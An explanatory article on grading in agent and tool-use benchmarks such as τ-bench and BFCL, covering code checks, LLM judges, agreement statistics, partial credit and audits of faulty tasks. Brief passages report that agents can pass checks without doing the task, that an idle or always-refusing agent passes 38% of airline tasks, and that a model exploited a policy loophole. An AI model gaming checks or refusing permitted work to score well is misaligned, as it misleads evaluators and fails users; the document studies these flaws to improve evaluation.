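# Code checks and LLM judges in agent and tool-use benchmarks: grading errors, weighted scores and small gaps

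## What does a grader do in an agent benchmark?

An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI agents. They usually publish the results as a leaderboard, a list of models with a percentage next to each. Each percentage is based on many decisions about whether a run counts as a success, and the grader makes those decisions. The grader can be a program, a language model or a person. Large benchmarks mostly use programs and language models, because people are slow and expensive.

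A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is a system built around an LLM that works towards a goal over many steps. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses tools such as web browsers or code executors, makes decisions in a loop, and determines for itself how to do the task. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators.

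### One request, from message to database

Suppose a benchmark contains a simulated airline, and a customer writes: "Move my booking to the 9:00 flight on 12 May." The customer currently holds a seat on the 14:30. The agent has no direct access to the airline's database and can only call functions that the benchmark's authors have written. So it looks up the booking, searches that day's flights, asks the customer to confirm, and then produces this:

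```
change_flight(booking_id="K7QX2M", flight="NA203", date="2026-05-12")
```

A tool call is an agent's structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The harness is the software that runs the agent, supplies its tools and limits, and records the result. When the agent makes a tool call, the harness executes the function. In a customer service task, the function might change a row in a database and return a short confirmation, after which the agent tells the customer that the change has gone through.

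The example is invented, but it closely resembles the airline tasks in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). The benchmark's airline has 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent must follow a written policy, and a second language model plays the customer.

When the agent stops, a grader can inspect the trajectory and the end state. The trajectory is the full record of messages, tool calls, results and observations. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), whose agents operate web browsers, defines it as a sequence that alternates between observations and actions, starts and ends with an observation, and includes the agent's reasoning with each action. In the airline example, the first four actions are the lookup, the search, the question to the customer and the change, and whatever comes back after each is the next observation. The end state in this example is the contents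 of the database. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a similar example, in which the agent may finish with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### What a program checks and what a judge reads

A programmatic grader needs a reference answer, which is the call, state or text recorded as correct in the benchmark. For the rebooking, it could compare the tool call's function, argument names and values with the allowed ones (AST matching), or it could ignore the calls and compare the final database with the expected one (state comparison). *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the airline tasks of the successor benchmark τ²-bench, applies strict state comparison, so a run succeeds only if its final database exactly matches the one left by a reference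 execution. A programmatic grader always gives the same verdict on the same run.

An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt that typically contains the request, some or all of the trajectory, and a rubric (a written list of criteria). A rubric for the rebooking might cover whether the agent moved the right booking to the right flight, whether it got the customer's consent before making the change, and whether it described any fare difference correctly. The program also checks the first criterion, but the bookings table doesn't record the other two.

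A database check and an LLM judge can grade the same run differently. In one run, the agent writes "You're all set for 9:00!" but never makes the tool call. A database check fails this run, while a judge that sees only the closing message has no evidence of the error. A judge that sees the whole trajectory can catch it, but only if it notices that the call is missing. In another run, the agent makes the right change without asking first. The database check passes this run because the end state is correct, even though the agent broke the policy. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a full score from their own grader may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run, since an agent could process a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed.

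### From a run to a leaderboard

A score passes through several stages on its way to the leaderboard, and different things can go wrong at each.

If a task has two different end states that would both satisfy the customer, a program that accepts only one of them will fail good runs. Yao and colleagues tried to rule this out in τ-bench by rewriting the simulated customer's instructions until only one outcome was possible. They ran each retail task more than 40 times with an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading OpenAI model at the time, and checked every task with a low success rate. Some mistakes remained. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since incorporated a broad set of community fixes to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. The fixes came with τ³-bench, which the benchmark's co-author Barres dates to March 2026.

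Then the agent runs. Model outputs vary, so an agent may fail a task it completed earlier, and careful evaluators run each task several times. Results also depend on the harness, the software around the model. Anthropic points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the harness together.

The grader then gives a verdict on each run. A program can be too rigid or too narrow, an LLM judge can favour an answer for its length or position, and either can give a verdict that an expert would not have given.

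The benchmark then combines the verdicts into a sub-score, usually the share of runs that passed in one domain or on one skill. Yao and colleagues' airline domain has 50 tasks, so with one attempt at each, a single verdict moves the sub-score by two percentage points. A lead of two or three points may therefore not mean anything, even if every verdict is correct. The same verdicts can also yield different sub-scores. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent attempts. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, the chance of three successes in a row is $0.75^3$, or about 42%. In their 2024 experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%.

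Many leaderboards combine their sub-scores into a composite score, usually a weighted average. When one model is better at conversation and another at tool calls, the choice of weights can determine which model ranks higher.

### Checking the grader

Judging a grader's verdict wrong requires a better verdict to compare it with, which by convention comes from a human expert who has reviewed the run. Anthropic describes human grading as the "gold standard" and uses it to calibrate LLM judges. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to validate any automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Its guide does not cover agent evaluations but notes that many of its practices also apply to them. Scoring programs need the same check. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared its scoring program with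 human annotators on 120 hard tool-calling records and found 92.7% agreement.

Human experts set the standard for grading, but they sometimes disagree. Lù and colleagues employed six annotators who knew the websites and tasks from their own research, and had a second person relabel one batch of runs. The two labels matched on success 89.3% of the time. When experts differ on about one run in ten, a grader's 98% agreement with one of them would be hard to interpret. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, also call human experts the gold standard, but only one person labeled their 534 test items.

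Sometimes people disagree about what counts as success. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the result a better solution for the user, but the airline might disagree.

Grading errors can be counted by comparing grades with expert labels. Suppose experts review 100 runs of the rebooking task and find that 40 succeeded and 60 failed. A program and an LLM judge then each grade the same 100 runs.

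| | Program | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real success, grader passes it | 27 | 37 |
| Real failure, grader passes it (false pass) | 3 | 13 |
| Real success, grader fails it (false fail) | 13 | 3 |
| Real failure, grader fails it | 57 | 47 |

Precision is the share of passed runs that really succeeded, so false passes lower it. The program passes 30 runs, of which 27 succeeded (90%), and the judge passes 50, of which 37 succeeded (74%). Recall is the share of real successes that the grader passes, so false fails lower it. Of the 40 real successes, the program passes 27 (67.5%) and the judge passes 37 (92.5%). Both kinds of error make a leaderboard less accurate, but for training, Lù and colleagues put precision first because every false pass adds a failed run to the examples a model learns from.

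A grader's rate of agreement with the experts doesn't show whether it overstates or understates the success rate. The program and the judge each agree with the experts on 84 runs out of 100, but the program would report a success rate of 30% and the judge 50%, when the true rate is 40%.

It also hides luck. A grader that failed every run without looking would agree with the experts 60 times out of 100 here, and 95 times on a benchmark so hard that only five runs in a hundred succeed. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

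$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement two graders would reach by chance, given how often each passes a run. The program passes 30% of runs and the experts pass 40%, so $p_e = 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. Kappa is then $0.30 / 0.46$, or about 0.65. For the judge, $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.68, while the grader that fails every run has a kappa of zero.

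The invented numbers follow a pattern in Lù and colleagues' data, where the web benchmarks' official grading programs had higher overall precision than any of the LLM judges but missed far more of the real successes.

Errors of this size also distort comparisons between agents. Suppose a second agent really succeeds on 50% of its runs, against 40% for the first, and the program passes 67.5% of successes and 5% of failures for both. The second agent scores 36.25% and the first 30%, so a true lead of ten points shows up as about six. If the grader makes more mistakes on one agent than on the other, their order can change. Both graders in the table misgrade 16% of runs, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tests judges on 931 runs by agents operating smartphones, finds that misgrading even 10–15% can shift the rankings substantially.

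### How language models became judges

For a long time, automatic grading of free text meant measuring overlap. BLEU, for translations, and ROUGE, for summaries, score a text by its similarity to a reference text. That works tolerably when there is a reference to match, but badly when a question has many good answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, compare chatbots' answers to 80 open-ended questions, and had 58 people, mostly graduate students, do the same. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. These widely quoted figures drop to 66% and 63% when ties are included. Zheng and colleagues put random agreement at 50% without ties and 33% with them, and a kappa-style correction for chance on that basis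 turns GPT-4's 85% and 66% into roughly 0.70 and 0.49. G-Eval, from the same year, gave GPT-4 explicit criteria and forms so that it could grade text without any reference, as *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) recounts.

LLM judging soon spread to agents. Verma and colleagues trace this to ToolLLM, a tool-use benchmark that used ChatGPT to compute pass rates and reported 87.1% agreement with humans. In 2024 Pan and colleagues tried four LLM judges on tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and the best one matched WebArena's own program on 80.6% of runs. That figure treats the program as correct, but Lù and colleagues later found that such programs miss some successes, so the judge may well have been right in some of the runs where the two disagreed. As LLM judges were put to new uses, tests of them expanded from chat preferences to agents' trajectories and, with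 *AJ-Bench* (2026), to live environments where the judge has to use tools before it can decide.

A judge that has read a chat answer has seen everything it needs to grade. An agent's sequence of tool calls can go wrong in the choice of tool, the arguments, the order of the calls or a forgotten part of the request, and Verma and colleagues stress that a judge that reliably catches one of these errors may miss another. Success can also depend on facts that no text contains. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the ordinary LLM judge as a function $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing it grades and $C$ is the context supplied with it. Suppose an airline's function returns "change confirmed" but the database then rejects the update. The customer is still booked on the original flight, and nothing in $x$ or $C$ shows it.

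A survey by You and colleagues describes a remedy, which is to let the judge open files, query the database or run the code again. A judge of the rebooking could then look up K7QX2M. But it would also be an agent, and its tool calls could fail. In the survey's comparison on three benchmarks, built mainly around preferences between answers, the gains from such judges were uneven.

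## How do programs score tool calls and end states?

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), run by researchers at UC Berkeley, originally graded tool calls as text. A model receives a request and a list of function definitions and writes a call, which a program compares with a reference answer. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that this method scales easily to thousands of functions. Because the functions are never run, they need only written definitions, not working implementations. τ-bench runs the calls and then grades the resulting database.

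### One call, piece by piece

An abstract syntax tree (AST) is the nested structure that a parser builds from a line of code. Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building AI applications, includes a version of the checker for BFCL's third release, and its code shows the steps the checker applies to a call, in order.

The checker first parses the model's text into a function name and named arguments with their values, so spacing, line breaks and argument order don't affect the result. An answer fails if it doesn't parse or if it contains two calls when the request needed one. The checker then checks that the function name matches and that every argument marked as required in the function's definition is present.

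Next it checks the arguments that the model supplied. The call fails if it includes an argument that isn't in both the definition and the reference answer. Each value must have the right type, so the text "2" fails where the definition asks for an integer, but a whole number passes where it asks for a decimal. The value must also appear in the reference answer's list of accepted values. Finally, it checks the optional arguments that the model left out. The model may omit one only if that argument's list of accepted values contains an empty entry.

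The first failed check ends the process, and the call scores 0. A call that gets through all of them scores 1.

Suppose the reference answer for the airline rebooking looks like this, with the first three arguments required:

```
change_flight
  booking_id:    ["K7QX2M"]
  flight:        ["NA203"]
  date:          ["2026-05-12", "12 May 2026"]
  checked_bags:  ["", 0]
```

Two agents write the call from the previous section, one with the date as "2026-05-12" and the other as "May 12, 2026".

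| Check | "2026-05-12" | "May 12, 2026" |
|---|---|---|
| The text parses as one call | pass | pass |
| Function name is `change_flight` | pass | pass |
| Required arguments are present | pass | pass |
| No unexpected arguments | pass | pass |
| All values are text, as defined | pass | pass |
| Booking and flight are accepted values | pass | pass |
| Date is an accepted value | pass | **fail** |
| `checked_bags` may be left out | pass | not reached |
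| Score | 1 | 0 |

Before comparing two pieces of text, the checker converts both to lower case and removes spaces and some punctuation: commas, full stops, slashes, hyphens, underscores, asterisks and carets. The first agent's date becomes `20260512`, which matches, as would "2026/05/12". The second agent's date becomes `may122026`, which matches neither of the accepted values, now `20260512` and `12may2026`. According to a comment in the code, the stripping is meant to avoid penalizing a model for writing "April 1,2024" instead of "April 1, 2024". It doesn't correct for a different order of day and month, so whoever writes the reference answer has to list that format too.

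The stripping leaves colons in place, and "9:00" and "09:00" still count as different times. It removes full stops, so "1.5" and "15" become the same value if the function takes them as text. The parser keeps named arguments but drops most unnamed ones, so `change_flight("K7QX2M", "NA203", "2026-05-12")` would fail for missing its required arguments, even though it is valid Python.

The second agent gets a zero, the same score as an agent that moves the customer to the wrong flight. The zero is fair if the airline's function returns an error for "May 12, 2026", but not if it accepts the date, and this can't be determined without running the call.

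BFCL has also had categories in which a program runs the call. Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a page from a collection of ready-to-run benchmarks, reproduces a record from one of them. The user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants the odds of exactly five sixes in 20 rolls. The model has one function available, and the reference answer is `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`, which gives about 0.13%. A model could instead count the fifteen rolls that aren't sixes and write `k=15, p=0.4`, which describes the same event and gives the same probability. Comparing results would pass this call, rounding error aside, but AST matching against the reference call would fail it.

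Some BFCL requests don't fit any of the available functions, so the right response is to make no call. For these requests, the checker in Llama Stack gives the model a score of 1 if the parser finds no call. A call that doesn't parse also counts as no call, so a model that tried to use an irrelevant function but got the syntax wrong would still score 1.

### Several calls in any order

A request for the weather in three cities needs three calls, which can be made in any order. BFCL has a "parallel" category for requests like this. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), the calls in this category don't use one another's outputs, so a system could run them at the same time. In the "parallel multiple" category, the model must also choose among several functions.

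The checker in Llama Stack first counts the model's calls and fails the answer if the number is wrong. It then takes the first reference call and compares it with the model's calls one at a time, using the single-call procedure above. It pairs the reference call with the first call that passes and removes that call from later comparisons. It repeats this for each remaining reference call in order. If any reference call has no match, the whole answer scores 0.

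This kind of matching is greedy, meaning it keeps the first pairing that works and never revisits it. This is usually harmless, but it can fail a correct answer when the lists of accepted values overlap. Suppose a family has two bookings to move. The first reference call accepts NA203 or NA205 for any booking, and the second accepts only NA203. If the model writes a call with NA203 and then one with NA205, the first reference call is matched to NA203. That leaves NA205 for the second, so the answer fails, although the opposite pairing would have worked. The problem doesn't arise when the reference calls name different cities or different bookings.

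*ComplexFuncBench* (2025), whose tasks average about five calls, uses a more careful method. It converts the text of each call into a numerical representation and pairs the calls with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard way to find the best overall pairing between two lists. It then checks whether the paired calls are equivalent.

All-or-nothing matching can also serve as a training reward. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trains models on 300 of BFCL's parallel and parallel-multiple examples. The reward is 1 if the function names, arguments and structure of a model's calls all match the reference answer after normalisation, and 0 otherwise. Calls are sorted before matching if their order doesn't matter.

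### Conversations, searches and memory

BFCL's third version added conversations with several user turns, in which the model's calls act on simulated systems such as a file system. A model can usually complete such a task in many ways, so matching its calls one by one against a reference would fail too many good runs. *BFCL-v3*, from the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit that runs the benchmark, describes two checks that replace this matching.

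The state check compares the simulated system with its expected condition at the end of each turn. If the user asked for a new folder, the folder must exist. This works for anything that writes or deletes. It's useless for a question like "What's the share price?", because looking up a price changes nothing, and an agent that invented the number would leave the same state. The response check covers these cases by searching the agent's trajectory for the minimum set of calls the task needs. It allows extra calls, so an agent can list the contents of a directory three times without penalty. An agent that takes more than 20 steps in one turn fails.

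BFCL gives a multi-turn conversation a score of 1 only if every turn passes, so three correct turns followed by a wrong one score the same as four wrong turns. If a model gets each turn right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a four-turn conversation only $0.9^4$, or about 66%, of the time. This strictness is reasonable in that the user wanted all four things done, but the user's messages are fixed in advance. After a mistake in the second turn, the third message may refer to a file that doesn't exist, where a real user would have said something else. BFCL could instead start every turn from the correct state and grade it separately, but it would then no longer measure whether a model can keep a long conversation on track.

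Version 4 added web search and memory tasks, which make up 40% of the overall score, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*. It has two sets of 100 search questions and three sets of 155 memory questions, with one memory set for each way of storing information between conversations. For these tasks, the checker compares a short final answer with a list of accepted answers. One search question asks for the richest person, as of April 2025, from the country that produces the world's most expensive tea. The agent has to identify the tea, then the country, then the person, and the accepted answer is Zhang Yiming.

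Even comparing two names requires choosing a rule. Strict equality would fail "Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance" because of the extra words. Accepting any answer that contains the name would pass it, but would also pass an agent that hedged by listing five billionaires. Keeping the final answer short reduces both problems.

### τ-bench multiplies two checks

τ-bench goes further than BFCL's conversations and puts no conditions on the calls at all. Yao and colleagues define the reward for a run as

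$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated goal state, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages to the customer contain all the required information, and 0 otherwise. The product is therefore 1 only when both checks pass.

In one of the retail tasks, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only the return or the exchange, so Davis prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The goal state is the database after a single change, the return of the water bottle with the refund going to the right credit card. The required information is two strings, "54.04" and "41.64", which must appear somewhere in the agent's messages to the customer.

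An agent that returns the bottle but mentions only the \$54.04 scores $1 \times 0 = 0$, and one that quotes both amounts but then processes the exchange scores $0 \times 1 = 0$. An agent that rounds the amount to "about \$54" also scores 0, because its reply doesn't contain "54.04".

The formula doesn't include the steps the agent took. τ-bench's functions are deterministic, so the same change to the same database always has the same result, and functions that only read leave the database unchanged. One agent might look up the order, calculate both savings and process the return in a handful of steps. Another might open the customer's profile, check the order twice, look through the whole list of office chairs and ask an unnecessary question before processing the same return. Both end with the same database, and both pass if they quote the two amounts. Differences in the simulated customer's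 wording between runs don't affect the comparison either.

The agent doesn't have this freedom with calls that write to the database. If it returns the water bottle and also an item the customer didn't ask to return, the final database differs from the expected one and the agent fails. It also can't easily undo a mistake, because the retail policy allows only one return or exchange for each delivered order.

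The reward is 0 for any failure, whether the agent fixes four of a customer's five addresses or never looks at the account. In 2024 Yao and colleagues examined the failed runs of a GPT-4o agent and found 36 that were the agent's fault. In just over half of these, the agent used a wrong argument in a tool call or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In a quarter, it made the wrong decision, usually by misapplying the shop's rules. In the remaining 19%, it completed only part of a request with several parts.

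### Partial credit

Verma and colleagues' benchmark, which tests LLM judges on tool-calling plans, uses a scoring program that gives credit for parts of a plan. Let $E$ be the reference sequence of $|E|$ calls, $G$ the agent's sequence of $|G|$ calls, and $n$ the number of different functions in the reference plan. When neither sequence is empty, the four scores are as follows.

Tool selection takes off points for the $w$ functions that the agent used although they aren't in the reference plan, and for the $m$ functions that it missed:

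$$p^{\text{tool}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{w + m}{n}\right)$$

Argument structure is an average over the agent's calls:

$$p^{\text{param}} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} s(g)$$

$s(g)$ is 1 if the call has exactly the expected argument names, 0.5 if it has all of them plus extra ones, and 0 if any are missing or the function isn't in the reference plan.

Order compares the two sequences position by position. If both have the same function in $k$ positions, then

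$$p^{\text{seq}} = \frac{k}{|E|}$$

Coverage is the share of expected functions that the agent used at all:

$$p^{\text{cov}} = \frac{n - m}{n}$$

When they need a single number, Verma and colleagues take the plain average of the four.

Suppose the reference plan for the rebooking is `get_booking(booking_id)`, `search_flights(date)` and `change_flight(booking_id, flight, date)`. An agent calls `get_booking(booking_id)` and then `search_flights(date, cabin)`, but it never changes the flight before calling `send_email(booking_id, text)` to tell the customer that everything is arranged.

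For tool selection, one function is wrong (`send_email`) and one is missing (`change_flight`). The score is $1 - 2/3 = 1/3$, so swapping one function for another lowers the score twice as much as leaving it out. For argument structure, the three calls score 1, 0.5 (because of the extra `cabin`) and 0, which average 0.5. Two of the three positions match, so the order score is $2/3$. Two of the three expected functions occur, so coverage is also $2/3$. The average of the four scores is 0.54.

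A second agent does the whole job correctly but starts with an extra call, `get_user(user_id)`, to check the customer's profile.

| | Never changes the flight | Changes it after an extra lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Tool selection | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Argument structure | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Order | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Coverage | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Final database correct? | no | yes |

The second agent scores 0 for order because the extra call at the start shifts every later call by one place, so no position matches. Its average is barely higher than that of an agent that told the customer something false. A comparison of end states would give one agent 0 and the other 1.

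The formulas also compare only the names of arguments, not their values, so a plan that moves somebody else's booking to the wrong day can score a perfect 1 on all four. Verma and colleagues use the scores as a reference for testing judges, and the scores do help to locate an error in a plan. They would be a poor measure of whether an agent can be trusted with a booking system.

Other benchmarks give partial credit while staying closer to AST matching. *CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) reports whether each answer has the right functions and argument names and, separately, whether the whole answer, including values, is identical to the reference. The rebooking with "May 12, 2026" would pass the first check and fail the second, and together these results describe it fairly. *CONFETTI* (2025) scores function names and argument names as right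 or wrong but gives graded credit for text values, because many of its 86 functions take free text and a reasonable wording can differ from the recorded one.

### A different winner

Partial credit can change which agent ranks first. Suppose two agents each attempt ten rebookings with the three-call reference plan above. Agent A completes six. In the other four, it makes only one call, which transfers the customer to a human colleague. That call isn't in the plan, so each of these runs scores 0 on all four measures. Agent B completes four. In the other six, it looks up the booking, searches for flights and then stops. Each of those six scores $2/3$ for tool selection, 1 for argument structure, $2/3$ for order and $2/3$ for coverage, an average of 0.75.

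| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed rebookings | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| All-or-nothing score | 60% | 40% |
| Partial-credit score | 60% | 85% |

Agent B goes from 20 points behind to 25 points ahead, and no grader has made a mistake by its own rules.

An airline should prefer agent A. Six of its customers got their flight and the other four reached someone who could help, while six of agent B's customers are still booked on the 14:30 flight. A developer might reasonably prefer to work on agent B, because its one consistent fault, stopping before the last step, may be easy to fix. So a leaderboard that readers will use to judge whether agents complete tasks should put the all-or-nothing score first. Partial credit is more useful beside it, for diagnosing faults. It also helps to compare agents when tasks are so hard that nearly every all-or-nothing score is 0.

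### Repeatable, cheap and open to inspection

Because these verdicts are repeatable, anyone who has the runs can grade them again. Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the page for the benchmark's software package, describes one command that collects and stores a model's answers and another that scores them. If the maintainers correct a reference answer, they can rescore old answers without paying to run the model again. A new run may produce different answers, especially in the search tasks, where the web pages may have changed.

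Grading a task by comparing two small databases adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. In Yao and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a retail task cost about \$0.38 for the GPT-4o agent and \$0.23 for the simulated customer. Setup is the expensive part, because someone has to build the simulated shop, write its functions and annotate each goal state. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues call such systems costly to build and revise, and propose having language models simulate them instead.

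A programmatic verdict also comes with a reason that a person can look up. When the checker in Llama Stack fails the rebooking with "May 12, 2026", it returns the error type `value_error:string`, the name of the argument, the model's value and the accepted values. Anyone who thinks the verdict is unfair can find the line of code responsible. Mistakes in the grader can also be found by reading the code. For example, some of BFCL's executable functions return figures that change over time, so the checker allows the result to differ from the recorded one. A comment in the code gives the allowance as 5%, but the constant the program uses is 0.2, or 20%.

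## When do programmatic checks give the wrong verdict?

A programmatic check can give the wrong verdict every time if its reference answer is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls τ-bench well suited to its purpose partly because comparing databases gives "unambiguous success criteria". But a person has to write the expected database for each task, and can make a mistake. In one of τ-bench's airline tasks, the reference answer sends a \$150 certificate to a passenger with a delayed flight. The airline's policy allows this only after a change or cancellation, and the passenger wants neither, so the agent should send nothing, as Cuadron, Yu and colleagues point out in *SABER* (2025). An agent that follows the policy fails this task on every attempt, while an agent that breaks it by sending the certificate passes.

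A wrong reference answer like this one causes both false passes and false fails. A grader with a correct reference answer can still misgrade runs if it is too loose or too strict. A grader that only looked for flight NA203 in the bookings table would pass an agent that booked it for the wrong customer. A grader that rejects "May 12, 2026", when the airline's own function accepts it, fails an agent that did nothing wrong. Relaxing a strict check can easily make it too loose, so it helps to know which fault a benchmark has before trying to fix it.

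### A checklist for ten benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions for a trustworthy score. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a success exactly when the agent has completed the task. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task exactly when it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. If the flight search in the rebooking task returned an error for every date, the program would be right to fail every agent, so outcome validity would hold. The task would lack task validity, because even agents with the ability being measured would score zero.

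Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, added items on how to report results, and applied it to ten popular open-source benchmarks. SWE-bench, SWE-Lancer, KernelBench, BIRD and MLE-bench test software and machine-learning engineering. In τ-bench, WebArena and OSWorld, agents act on simulated or real systems. Cybench tests cybersecurity, and GAIA tests general assistance. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting.

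Those counts give large and small flaws equal weight. WebArena's flaws, some of them in its string matching, inflated scores by no more than 5.2%. The error was much larger in KernelBench, which tests how well models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier study, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. Its grader compares each kernel's output with that of a trusted implementation on random inputs, but only the numbers in those inputs varied, while their shape and memory layout stayed the same. A kernel that worked for only one shape and layout could therefore pass.

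OSWorld, which tests agents that operate a desktop computer, had the opposite problem. For some tasks, its grader looks for particular elements on live web pages. These checks were correct when written, but the websites changed after the benchmark came out and the grader kept applying the outdated checks. This broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section and lowered a leading open-source agent's score there by 28 points.

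### How an agent passes by doing nothing

Zhu and colleagues also ran τ-bench on an agent that stops immediately, without making a tool call or answering the customer. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where they report 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o.

τ-bench can give a full pass to an agent that does nothing, because it multiplies a database score by an output score and such an agent can get a 1 on both. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. A correct refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing also gets a 1 for the database. Most of these tasks don't require the agent to provide any information, so the output check has no strings to look for in its messages and gives it a 1 as well.

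The idle agent behaves identically every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every value of *k*, while a real agent's pass^k falls as *k* grows. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents repeatedly on the original airline tasks, using models that included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents' average pass^5 was 20.8%, well below the idle agent's 38%.

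The real agents' passes on these tasks may have been deserved. An agent that looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and explains the rule acts correctly, and it leaves the same database as the idle agent. But the program also passes an agent that crashes after the greeting or one that refuses every request. A tendency to refuse raises an agent's chances of passing on more than a third of the airline tasks, whether or not the agent can apply the rules.

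Some of the empty reference answers were wrong. In at least three airline tasks, the reference answer contained no tool calls, while Cuadron and colleagues' corrected answers book, change or cancel a flight. Under the old answers, an agent that did nothing left the database in the expected state, and an agent that served the customer failed.

Agents can sometimes satisfy a check without doing the task, and Kirgis and colleagues list documented cases from coding, web and cybersecurity benchmarks.

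### Faults in half of the airline tasks

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by Princeton University researchers, lists two sets of results for τ-bench's airline domain. HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or specification. Its *τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers the other 26 and describes the faults in the rest. Some reference answers had the wrong passenger's details or a value of the wrong type, so correct actions didn't match. Others contradicted the policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that it doesn't allow agents to cancel. Some descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks referred to past dates, which made the requested action impossible.

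Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the 50 tasks and found faults in 25: nine conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. In one task, the function for upgrading a cabin changed the price but not the cabin. In another, the simulated customer wanted to cancel a reservation, but the instructions didn't specify which one. After finishing their review, Kirgis and colleagues learned that Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon had already audited the same tasks and flagged 24. The two teams flagged 20 of the same tasks and agreed on 41 of the 50 overall (a kappa of 0.64). The estimate that about half the tasks are faulty therefore looks solid, but it is less certain which tasks those are.

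Removing the faulty tasks nearly doubled average pass^5 for the 13 agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested, from 20.8% to 40.0% on the 25 tasks they considered sound. HAL's single-attempt scores also rose. Its 13 entries range from 21.3% to 58.8% on the full set and from 32.1% to 83.1% on the clean one. The scores are also further apart on the clean set. Tasks that every agent fails can't separate good agents from bad ones, and including enough of them makes all agents look similar.

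Cuadron and colleagues corrected the tasks instead of removing them, and ran three 2025 models on both versions.

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | +33.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | +9.2 |

GPT-5 goes from last to first on the corrected tasks. Its last place may have been partly bad luck, since the original gaps were small and each score was an average of three runs over 50 tasks. Its new 20-point lead over Qwen3 is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-5 may have followed the policy more closely than the other models and been marked wrong for it because the reference answers were faulty, though the scores alone can't establish this. Better grading also doesn't explain the whole rise, because Cuadron and colleagues made some tasks easier to carry out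 by rewriting instructions that lacked detail. They counted 31 such tasks among the 50 airline tasks.

The faults also distorted the measured benefit of SABER, which was the original subject of the study. SABER is an add-on for agents that, among other things, asks the customer to confirm before any call that changes the database. It raised GPT-5's score by 17 points on the original airline tasks but by only 3 on the corrected ones. For Qwen3, the gain grew from 14 points on the original tasks to almost 20 on the corrected ones. Anyone choosing between models, or deciding whether the add-on was worth its extra questions, would have drawn different conclusions from the two versions.

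The retail tasks had fewer such problems. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that errors capped scores at around 92% for retail and roughly 70% for airline. That fits with Yao and colleagues' repeated trial runs of the retail tasks.

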